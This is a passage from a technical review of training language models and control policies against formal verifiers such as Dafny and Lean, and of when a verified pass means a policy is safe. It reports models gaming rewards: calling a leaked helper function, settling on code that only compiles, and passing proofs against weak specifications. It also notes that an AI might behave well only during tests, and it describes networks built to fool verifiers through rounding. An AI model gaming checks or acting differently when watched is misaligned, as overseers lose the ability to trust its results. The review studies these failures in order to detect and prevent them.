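- **Leaked answers.** In an exercise about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer. The model called that function.
- **Code that only compiles.** The model settled on templates that earned the 0.1 for compiling even when the proof failed.

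The cowbell program, an example of the first pattern, is wrong despite its valid proof. The farm program, an example of the second, is right and a user could be happy with it, but the model only practised finding the helper function.

The reward already guarded against cheating by giving 0 to any program that changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof, for example by adding `assume false`, which makes anything provable. The cowbell program does neither, so it would also count as a success under the thesis's stricter measure, which checks only for changes to the specification and forbidden commands. Catching it requires testing whether the specification is too weak.

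Tan then had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the written description, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 0.3 per cent, peaked at 24.7 per cent and finished at 9.7 per cent.

The fall from 58.1 to 9.7 per cent does not measure how much of the first result came from exploiting specifications, because the filtered tasks came from a larger collection than the original exercises, the filter also removed the easiest tasks, and the model had to give its answers in a new format. Five exercises are also too few to show how common the exploitation was, and the thesis describes its inspection of them as diagnostic rather than exhaustive.

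### Reconciling the figures

The thesis reports several figures for each run, and its headline comparisons mix them. All the figures in this table are for held-out tasks:

| Run | Measure | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original exercises, one attempt, 7B model | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks, one attempt, 7B model | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
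| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts, 30B model | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The 58.1 per cent comes from the best checkpoint of its run and the 9.7 per cent from the final checkpoint of another. At the best checkpoint of the first run, the training reward was 59.5 per cent, almost the same as on held-out tasks. By the end, the training reward had risen to 75.2 per cent while the held-out reward had fallen to 53.9 per cent, which suggests overfitting. In the second run, the held-out reward fell and so did the training reward, from 19.7 to 9.0 per cent. Overfitting doesn't explain that decline, and the model seems instead to have lost some of what it had learned.

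The average reward also differs from the share of programs that verify, because it gives partial credit to programs that only compile. If a share $v$ of the programs verifies and a share $b$ only compiles, the average is $v + 0.1b$. For an average of 58.1 per cent, $v$ must lie between 53.4 and 58.1 per cent. For an average of 9.7 per cent, $v$ could be anywhere from zero to 9.7 per cent, because a model would get the same score if 97 per cent of its programs compiled and none verified. The abstract of the thesis calls 9.7 per cent a "verified pass rate", but this measurement can't show that 9.7 per cent of the programs verified.

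### Returning the error messages

For the third run, Tan gave the model up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the next prompt contained the task, the failed program and Dafny's error messages. The reward for a first success on attempt $t$ was $0.75^{t-1}$, or 0.42 on the fourth attempt. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

This is a counterexample loop in which the language model is the learner. Within a task, the model learns from the prompt, which carries information from one attempt to the next. Its weights change only after the rewards for whole groups are available.

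The likeness to CEGIS is limited, though. Dafny's message usually identifies a condition that the solver couldn't prove, rather than a counterexample, and a correct program gets the same kind of message if its loop invariant is too weak. A CEGIS learner has to handle every counterexample found so far, while the prompt in this experiment contained only the latest failure, so the model could repeat an earlier mistake. As with other neural learners, running out of attempts doesn't show that no solution exists.

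In practice, the loop rarely repaired a failed program. In 87 of 320 logged episodes on held-out tasks, the model's first attempt passed verification. Later attempts succeeded in only three of the other 233, so retries raised the success rate by about one percentage point. In more than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the later attempts shrank to empty or nearly empty programs.

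One successful repair is an example of what the model was meant to learn from the loop. The task was to find the largest number in an array, and the invariant in the first attempt was too weak for the proof. Dafny accepted the fourth attempt, which split the invariant into two facts: the current maximum occurs in the part of the array already searched, and nothing in that part is larger.

The training curves show a success rate of about 10 per cent because they measure success per attempt, while the 31.1 per cent figure is per episode. An episode can contain only one success and lasted 3.14 attempts on average, so the rate per attempt is 31.1 divided by 3.14, or 9.9 per cent.

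The multi-turn training mainly improved the model's first attempts. Errors in the answer format fell from about 70 per cent of attempts to 1 or 2 per cent, and the share of programs that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 per cent. The improvement over the second run also can't be credited to the error messages alone, because the third run used a model about four times as large, a different training system and a different reward. Tan acknowledges this and proposes training on recorded pairs of failed and repaired programs.

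### Getting a first success

When every program in a group fails, a trainer can choose different tasks, take more samples or prepare the model better.

Discarding uniform groups leaves the tasks that the model sometimes solves. In the first Dafny run, many of these tasks had weak specifications. Removing the weakly specified tasks made the reward more faithful but rarer, and left only 919 training tasks. Tan suggests a curriculum that starts with tasks the model solves occasionally and moves to harder ones as it improves, while still excluding those with weak specifications.

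Sampling more candidates helps if the pass rate isn't zero. Tan mentions that Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving model, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts on average, 25,600 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) also mentions test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a single problem while it tries to solve it.

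The checker has to keep up with all these attempts. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, describes training steps that produce thousands of candidate proofs at once. It also warns that if a checker accepts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the model would learn to use it in place of real proofs.

A supervised warm start means training the model on existing solutions before reinforcement learning begins. *Re:Form* reports that this let even a half-billion-parameter model write Dafny programs that pass verification. The Lean model in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) also went through supervised training before reinforcement learning, and it solved 587 of the 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench. According to *AIProver* (2026), half of the supervised training tokens were records of agents working in Lean, and the developers filtered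 out cases where an agent declared success without compiling its proof.

A warm start can also make a model worse. After Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on reference solutions, the share of held-out Dafny tasks it solved with a verified program fell from 66.1 to 53.2 per cent. They argue that a model can learn from finished proofs what a completed repair looks like, but not which repair to try when a proof is failing. Training on reference solutions probably makes the most sense for a model that can hardly write the language yet.

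### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A model that can't prove a whole theorem may be able to prove smaller statements, called lemmas, that together imply it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method for Lean on this idea. The model splits the claim that a program meets its specification into lemmas, then tries to prove each one.

Each split gets a score between 0 and 1. It scores zero unless Lean confirms that the lemmas imply the original claim and a quick search with random inputs finds no counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are. With $d$ for the number of logical and program operators in a statement, the score for splitting a claim $G$ into lemmas $L_1, \dots, L_k$ is

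$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{T\log\sum_i e^{d(L_i)/T}}{d(G)}\right)$$

The numerator is a smoothed maximum, so the score depends mainly on the most complex lemma. In one example, a claim with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. With $T = 1$, the numerator is 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

The score gives the model a graded reward before it has proved anything, and group-based reinforcement learning uses this reward to improve how the model splits problems into lemmas. Proving a lemma still gives only a pass or a fail, and simply adding the two objectives would let the graded one dominate. The method therefore trains proving by imitation, using successful proofs from the model itself or, if it fails too often, from a stronger model. It also adds lemmas from successful splits to the training problems, which creates a curriculum of easier tasks.

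The 8-billion-parameter model proved 62.0 per cent of 427 tasks, 2.6 times as many as the best baseline, but the two were not given the same amount of computation. The paper describes reinforcement learning as a "modest but consistent refinement" of the supervised model. That model had learned from 432,000 examples generated by larger models, so most of the skill probably came from those larger models. The operator count is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short statement can be very hard to prove.

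Other Lean systems change how often the model gets feedback. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verdict on each proof step as well as on the whole proof, and reports consistent gains over training on the whole-proof verdict alone, with no extra training overhead. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) checks its work lemma by lemma, since its developers consider feedback after every step too frequent and feedback after the whole proof too rare.

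Splitting doesn't always help. In the second half of the thesis, Tan kept the model fixed (GPT-5.3 Codex) and varied the program that managed its search for Lean proofs. A simple loop that asked for a whole solution and returned the errors solved 12 of 26 tasks. Splitting without a good repair loop solved 7, and adding repair raised that to 14. The best version solved 18, but it called the model about 20 times as often as the simple loop. On 30 harder tasks from a real cryptography library, splitting solved only two, while a simpler loop with access to Lean tools solved five.

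### Counting proof obligations

A verifier's error report contains more information than its verdict. To check a program, Dafny derives a list of proof obligations, such as "this index stays inside the array", and reports the ones it couldn't prove. Ma and colleagues turn this report into a reward. They sort the obligations into categories and count how many of each the task requires before the model starts. With $N_c$ for the number in category $c$, $e_c$ for the failures there and $w_c$ for the category's weight, the score is

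$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, \max(0, N_c - e_c)/N_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Suppose a task has three conditions on its result (total weight 1), two array accesses (total weight 0.5) and one loop that must end (weight 0.25). A program that fails only one of the three result conditions scores 0.81. Because the counts are fixed in advance, adding a trivially provable loop invariant such as "true" earns nothing.

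A verified program gets 2 extra points. If the program has changed the specification, it loses a point and gets no bonus, so it scores at most 0. If it has assumed something it should have proved, it scores at most −2. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, so neither form of cheating can score higher. This audit detects changes to a specification, but not whether the original was too weak, so the cowbell program would still earn full marks.

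In training, a second model that specialises in annotations also tries to complete each proof, and the better of the two versions counts. The table shows the share of held-out Dafny tasks solved by the 35-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Adding proof annotations | Writing program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass/fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
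| Obligation reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The obligation reward made a large difference when the model had to write the program too. The model trained with it reached 88.7 per cent even without the annotation specialist. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the pass/fail reward giving no signal when a whole group fails. That is surely part of the reason, but the untrained model passed about equally often on both kinds of task, so a low average pass rate can't explain why only one kind benefited. Results within each group may have been more uniform when the model had to write programs. The reported figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks.

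The model's success rate in writing verified programs also rose from 17.2 to 36.6 per cent in Verus, a language it had not seen in this training.

In another experiment, passing the proof checker did not ensure that the code did what the user wanted. A language model had to fix reported problems in real Python projects by writing a patch, along with a separate Python program that modelled the required behaviour and could be formally verified. At the best checkpoints, 88.1 per cent of these programs passed the checker, but only 72.5 per cent of the patches passed the projects' own tests. The proof covered only the separate program, and nothing required the patch to match it.

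### Strong models without special training

Some of the best results in 2026 come from general models that had no extra training for the task. Ganguly and colleagues connected Anthropic's Fable-5, one such model, to Lean and let it start copies of itself to work on separate lemmas. It settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verified programs, by proving either the claim or its negation. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Code-Prover had proved 68.8 per cent of them earlier in the year.

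A proof of the negation shows that the claim about the program is false, so the system can stop trying to prove it. The Dafny loop has no way to show that a claim is false.

Because VERINA had become too easy, the same researchers built harder tasks by translating Rust programs into Lean, where a proof must also handle details such as arithmetic overflow. Their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 claims, given 30 minutes for each. The task generator deliberately includes some false claims, so even a perfect prover would score below 100 per cent. The tasks could serve as training data, with a reward for either a proof or a refutation, but nobody has reported training on them yet.

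*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) shows that even splitting a proof into lemmas may be unnecessary. Its program returns Lean's errors, lets the model try again, and periodically condenses the record into a summary of proven facts and failed ideas. With GPT-5.5 it solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. With a cheaper model it solved 598, at about three-quarters of the cost of a lemma-planning system that solved 597 with the same model. By contrast, the 233 Dafny episodes produced only three repairs. The models in *h1* are far stronger, but the summary may also help, since it preserves lessons from more than the latest failure.

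This system also exposed faulty specifications by quickly disproving several formal statements of famous conjectures, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked one of its assumptions.

These results weaken the case for training a specialised model when a strong general one is available, but training still makes sense for a smaller model that has to run cheaply or privately. Trained with the obligation reward, the 35-billion-parameter model reached 93.5 per cent on writing verified Dafny programs, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 97.6 per cent. It was far behind on the task of adding only annotations, at 76.7 per cent compared with 95.4.

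### Tool-using agents under formal rules

A language model that uses tools takes many actions before its task is done, so temporal logic suits it well. The rule "never send a file before a manager has approved it" becomes

$$(G\,\neg\textit{send}) \lor (\neg\textit{send}\ U\ \textit{approved})$$

An automaton with three states can check this rule from the log of tool calls, and group-based training can use its verdict directly. The verdict covers only one run, so verifying the agent itself would require an environment model of the websites, files and people it deals with.

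The same automaton could act as a shield and block the call to "send" until the approval arrives. For this one rule, the guarantee would hold whatever the model does, provided the automaton recognises every way of sending a file. An agent that pastes the text into a web form may have broken the rule without calling "send".

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses formal rules to reward an agent's intermediate steps. The agent writes a workflow for its task and carries it out. A larger language model then translates the workflow into these rules and divides the record of the run into matching segments, while a verifier checks the final state of the environment. Because the rules come from the agent's own workflow and describe how to complete the task, an agent that plans an unsafe step and follows its plan could still earn the reward for that step, unless a separate rule forbids it.

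## Judging whether a pass means the policy is safe

The verdict "satisfied" applies to one specification, one environment model, one set of starting states and one run length, and it holds only if the verifier made no mistake. A policy can pass and still be unsafe if the specification is too weak, if the model leaves something out, if the verifier or its arithmetic is wrong, or if real runs start outside the verified set or last longer than the verified length. Researchers have documented all of these problems, and an engineer can test for them before accepting a policy.

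### Vacuous passes

Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop whenever an alarm sounds:

$$G(\textit{alarm} \Rightarrow F\,\textit{stop})$$

If nothing in the environment model can set off the alarm, every policy satisfies this formula, including one that never stops. In this case, called a vacuous pass, the verifier correctly returns "satisfied" because an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false.

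When engineers first verify a new hardware design, typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously, according to an observation from IBM's laboratory in Haifa cited in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010). Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The observation dates from 1997 and concerns circuits, so the rate for learned policies may be quite different.

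A vacuity test replaces the part of the formula that should matter with "false" and runs the verifier again. Here the formula becomes G(*alarm* ⇒ false), which means the alarm never sounds. If the policy still passes, the original pass did not depend on its stopping behaviour. For temporal logic, tools can largely automate this test. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that usually decide whether a software agent has finished its task.

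The same idea applies to recorded runs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) classes a run as vacuous if the triggering event never happens in it. Excluding vacuous runs can change the statistics a lot. If the alarm sounded in only 12 of 1,000 clean episodes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the robot ignores an alarm is 22 per cent, not the 0.3 per cent that the 3/n rule gives for 1,000 episodes.

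The alarm may also stay silent because of what the trained policy does. The robot may have learned to avoid smoke, which is good, or to park where the smoke sensor can't detect anything. Running a random policy in the same model helps show whether the model can produce an alarm at all. If it can, someone should check how the trained policy prevents it.

Contradictory assumptions have the same effect in a proof assistant, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. It had passed a check that its translation back into ordinary language was faithful to the original, but two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now tests for this by replacing each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion.

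### Specifications that rule out too little

A specification can pass the vacuity test and still allow bad behaviour. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. A language model wrote a specification that required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the answer [9] would satisfy the specification.

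*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of a specification as a training reward. Its models write specifications for existing Dafny programs. The verifier's verdict alone is a poor training signal here, because `ensures true`, which requires nothing of the result, passes for any program. *SpecRL* therefore runs each program on some inputs, records the outputs, and replaces them with wrong ones. Because the programs are deterministic, they can't produce these altered input-output pairs, and an accurate specification should reject them.

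One of their programs returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification in the table requires only that the result for a non-empty array be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the result to be one of the elements.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
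| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Dafny can verify the program against both the weak specification and the stronger one, so a pass/fail reward can't distinguish them. SpecRL gives 0.5 for a specification that verifies, plus up to 0.5 for the share of impossible pairs it rejects. The weak specification scores 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875, and the model can still score higher by covering the empty array. Trivially true specifications score zero, because otherwise the model could get reward by writing only those.

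On a separate set of harder programs, a 7-billion-parameter model's average rejection rate rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent, and the share of its answers that verified nearly doubled to 10.4 per cent. Both figures are still low. The verifier has to stay in the reward because a specification can reject every wrong answer by rejecting the right ones too. When a smaller model was trained without the verifier in its reward, its rejection rate rose from 22.2 to 29.4 per cent, but fewer of its answers verified than before reinforcement learning.

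Each program has only about 12 of these tests, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a specification is accurate. The method also treats the program's own output as correct, so if the program has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the buggy behavior.

An engineer can test a control policy's specification by writing down some unacceptable runs and checking that the specification rejects each one. For CartPole, the list should include a run in which the pole tips past 12 degrees and then recovers, and one in which the cart leaves the track with the pole upright. A specification that checks only the final angle accepts both. The engineer should also check that the specification accepts some acceptable runs, in case it is too strict.

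Wang and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem occurs in 13,716 files that language models had written for 762 Verus tasks. Only 42.3 per cent of the files the verifier accepted got through three further checks without a warning: a test for trivial specifications, a set of input–output examples, and a comparison with a reference specification. The examples alone rejected 23.6 per cent. Some of the other warnings may be false, because a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ.

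The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 files that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

### Environment models with something missing

Even a perfect specification doesn't help if the environment model omits the cause of the failure. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies this problem in "code world models", where a language model writes a program that simulates an environment and a planner uses the program to choose actions. The program passes if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

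In one experiment, a cart moves along a line with a small reward far to the left and a large one far to the right. A wall stops the cart before it can reach the large reward. The recorded runs use random actions, which rarely take the cart as far as the wall. If one run reaches the wall with probability $r$, $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. In the hardest setting, $r$ is 0.0024, so 40 runs all miss the wall with probability 0.91. By the 3/n rule, a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit requires about 1,250 runs.

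If no run hits the wall, no test on those runs can reveal that it is missing. Let $f$ be the true environment and $\hat f$ a model that is identical except that it has no wall. Write $M$ for the set of state–action pairs in which the cart hits the wall, and $D$ for the recorded pairs. The two functions agree everywhere outside $M$, and $D$ contains nothing from $M$, so

$$\hat f(s,a) = f(s,a) \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \in D$$

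Both models therefore get the same score on any measure that depends only on their predictions for the recorded pairs. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the error on the sample is exactly zero. Information about the wall has to come from another source, such as a drawing of the track.

The planner's model had no wall, so its best plan was to go right for the large reward, and the real cart got stuck against the wall in every episode. A verifier wouldn't have prevented this, since a proof that the cart reaches the large reward would be valid in that model. In another experiment, in a two-dimensional environment, random actions did better than the planner in all 100 paired comparisons.

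Comparing the model with transitions recorded from the finished policy's own runs is a more efficient remedy than collecting more random data. Aguilar Martín found that the region in which the sample could guarantee the model's accuracy covered only about 2 per cent of the misled planner's queries. For the cart, one run of the finished policy would reveal the wall. On a dangerous machine, the first runs should be slow, with a shield or a person ready to intervene.

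People who know the machine should also list its special modes, such as end stops, motor limits and sensor faults, and check that the model contains each one. A language model may not be able to work out the rule from a few examples. When the data for the one-dimensional tasks included hits, GPT-5-series models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For a two-dimensional forbidden region, none of 156 attempts produced the exact rule.

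### Verified policies on a real car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested how verified policies perform outside the model used to verify them. The researchers trained 12 networks to steer a small racing car through a corridor using 21 laser distance measurements, then tried to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls. The verifier succeeded for seven networks. Each network then drove a real car ten times in a corridor with the modelled dimensions. The real corridor had reflective surfaces, which can make the laser register a wall as open space, and the model didn't include this effect. The researchers covered most of these surfaces for one set of runs and left them uncovered for another.

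The table adds up their results in two ways. DDPG and TD3 are the two reinforcement learning algorithms they used.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Two of the verified networks each had nine safe runs out of ten with the surfaces covered. With the surfaces uncovered, one had two safe runs and the other had none.

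Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real corridor resembles the model. Their figures only weakly support this, because the unverified networks did just as well as the verified ones in the covered corridor. The comparison can't show that verification is useless either, because a network may be safe even if an attempt to prove it fails. Once the surfaces were uncovered, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of safe behaviour than verification was.

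The effort needed for the proof may have been more informative than the verdict. The verifier had to divide the starting range into smaller pieces for the two fragile networks than for the other five verified networks, which suggests that the fragile ones were more sensitive to their inputs. But the other five were all trained with TD3, so the data can't separate the effect of input sensitivity from that of the training algorithm.

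The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five laser measurements near the turn, but couldn't train a network that handled the missing measurements. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) continues the work by learning a noise model from real laser scans. It adds a filter that cleans up the measurements, then verifies one of the controllers again with the noise included. This is a good way to use a failure on hardware, but the new proof covers only the kinds of noise in the recorded scans.

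### Errors in the verifier and its arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results, so the order and precision of the operations can change the answer. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 because it can't represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it down to $2^{24}$.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks built to exploit such differences. They behave well in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour when a computer adds the numbers in a particular order or precision, and they misled every verifier tested. Rounding the bounds outwards, as *VESPA* does, protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding error, but a deployed network that adds the numbers in a different order can still produce a result outside the bounds.

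Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false results from a verifier that had been proven correct. The verifier certifies that small changes to an image can't change a network's classification, and its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates on three ordinary networks and found none at the usual size of image change. He then altered the networks by adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer it magnifies the rounding errors. He now found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for the three networks, though the alteration had reduced their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

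These were deliberately sabotaged image classifiers. For a policy trained in-house, rounding is probably a smaller risk than a missing wall, but it matters much more when the policy comes from a supplier with a reason to cheat.

Murray proposes calculating how far rounding can move the outputs and requiring that much extra margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also suggests quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic. A simpler test is to run the policy on the actual hardware with many recorded inputs and compare its outputs with a high-precision calculation. Large differences are a warning, but small ones don't rule out problems on other inputs.

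For ordinary programming errors, the remedy is instead to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check. In reachability analysis, the proof can be the list of boxes at each step. The checker only has to confirm that the first boxes contain every starting state, that each box leads only into the next step's boxes, and that no box crosses a safety limit. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the boxes, so the checker can be short enough for people to inspect or prove correct. If a bug in the verifier produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, so a false pass would also require a bug in the checker.

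An independent checker doesn't correct false assumptions. The proof assistant Rocq checked a proof of Murray's mathematics, but the program he ran is a separate Python version that has no such proof.

### Starts and horizons that are too small

A valid proof can also cover too short a time. In the CartPole audit, all six decision trees had proofs for 10 steps, but two of them had real failures within 200 steps. The racing car's proofs cover seven seconds, enough for one turn, from a starting range 20 centimetres wide.

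To extend such a proof to a whole lap, the verifier would have to show that the car leaves each turn with a position, speed and direction covered by the proof for the next turn. The proof could then repeat indefinitely, as it does for the toy version of Pong. Where this isn't possible, an engineer can use logs of real use to estimate how many runs start outside the proven region.

Training may also be able to enlarge the region. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between improving a robot's policy and expanding the set of starting states from which it passes a statistical test. They report that the size of the final region can be used to judge how good the policy is before running it on a real robot. Their guarantee is statistical, not a proof.

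### Why training finds the gaps

A flaw in a checker may be harmless until someone trains a policy against it. Suppose a language model answers a task correctly with probability 0.001 and exploits a weak specification with probability 0.01. The checker passes both kinds of answer, so 10 out of 11 early passes are exploits.

Training then widens the gap. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each kind of answer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $J$ is the total pass rate, the slope of $J$ for a passing answer is

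$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(1-J)$$

The exploit starts out ten times as probable as the correct answer, so its score rises ten times as fast. By the time the pass rate reaches 99 per cent, exploits outnumber correct answers by several hundred to one. Real networks share weights between answers, so the numbers will differ, but the reward still does not favour the correct answer. The Dafny model that returned 0 for the cowbell exercise had found an exploit of this kind.

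The example of the planner and the missing wall shows the same effect, even though the planner wasn't trained. Random actions almost never reached the part of the model that was wrong, but the planner went there every time because the error made that route look best.

Held-out properties can reveal when a policy passes without doing what the engineer wants. These are requirements that follow from the engineer's goal but aren't used in the reward or to choose between candidates. For the braking car, which can pass by never setting off, a useful held-out property is that it arrives within a minute. If the policy satisfies the training specification but fails the held-out property, it has probably found a gap in the specification. The engineer then has to fix the specification and write a new held-out property, because the old one has now influenced the design.

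SpecRL checks answers against reference specifications that its reward doesn't use. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that were provably at least as strong as the reference rose from 2.9 to 5.9 per cent. This suggests that the model learned more than how to pass its own tests, though only on a small share of tasks.

A second checker helps most when it can fail in different ways from the first. Two verifiers with the same environment model will both miss a wall that the model omits. Another 40 random runs of the cart would only lower the chance of missing that wall from 91 to 83 per cent. A test on the real cart, or a model that another team built from the engineering drawings, would be a much better second check.

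### An acceptance checklist

An engineer should be able to show evidence for each item before the policy goes into use:

| What to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The specification isn't vacuous | The vacuity test fails as it should, and each trigger occurs in some runs |
| It separates good behaviour from bad | Verdicts on lists of acceptable and unacceptable runs, written by someone who didn't train the policy |
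| The model fits the real system | Real transitions from the finished policy's own runs, all within the errors that the proof allows |
| The model includes the known special modes | A list of modes and faults, with the part of the model that covers each |
| The proof covers every case | "Satisfied" for every starting region, with no "unknown" |
| The proof is correct | A saved proof that a separate checker accepts |
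| The deployed policy is the verified one | The same weights and number format, and matching outputs on the real hardware |
| The proof covers actual use | Logs of real starts and run lengths, or a proof that can repeat |
| Training didn't exploit a gap | Results on held-out properties, and a record of how often anyone used them |
| The policy also passes ordinary tests | Fresh random episodes, run after choosing the policy |
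| Someone will notice if an assumption fails | A monitor that compares real states with the model's predictions, and a tested fallback |

If some evidence is missing, narrowing the claim is often better than rejecting the policy. For example, the racing car's proofs could support a claim about corridors without reflective surfaces, if someone first checks that each corridor has none.

### Can guarantees cover open environments?

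A corridor has fewer surprises than a city street or the internet, and researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees can ever cover those more open settings. Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose the guaranteed safe AI framework, argue that developers of powerful systems need formal guarantees because tests depend on the future resembling the past. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely may fail more often if other drivers learn that it always gives way and start driving more aggressively. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

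The bridge example supports the use of theory, but bridges face a fairly stable set of loads. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. They accept that this is demanding and that "harm" is hard to define formally. They suggest being cautious where the effects are uncertain, and using several specifications or a probability distribution over specifications.

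Some doubt that anyone can meet this requirement. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models that control robots, argues that a guarantee is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of its own state and the assumptions in the model, and that new conditions weaken the verification as well as the policy. This happened on a small scale with the racing car, where reflections misled the networks and invalidated the proofs. Allowing for uncertainty helps only with effects that someone thought to include.

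Hasan (2026) raises a broader objection in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, above some threshold $n$, a fixed sound verifier can't prove the combined statement "this interaction follows the rules and its complexity is greater than $n$". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every safe interaction above a given complexity.

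That conclusion doesn't follow, because the verifier only has to prove the first half of the statement. Suppose the rule is that a car's speed command must not exceed 20 m/s. A checker can compare the command with 20 however complicated the camera image is. It can't prove that the image is complicated, but nobody needs that proof. So the theorem doesn't rule out guarantees in complex environments. The real difficulty is still the environment model.

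Other researchers try to limit the guarantee to one part of the policy. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides a robot's policy into a large network that interprets the scene and a small safety module that chooses the final action. The module has its own simple sensors and receives only a limited signal from the large network, so a verifier can analyse the module alone. The researchers also transferred a policy from one simulated task to a physical robot.

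This seems promising only for dangers that a few measurements can reveal, as with a shield that uses a distance sensor. Supporters of broader guarantees would have to produce a specification and a world model for a rule such as "don't give anyone dangerous advice", then show that the model's predictions hold where its designers never collected data.
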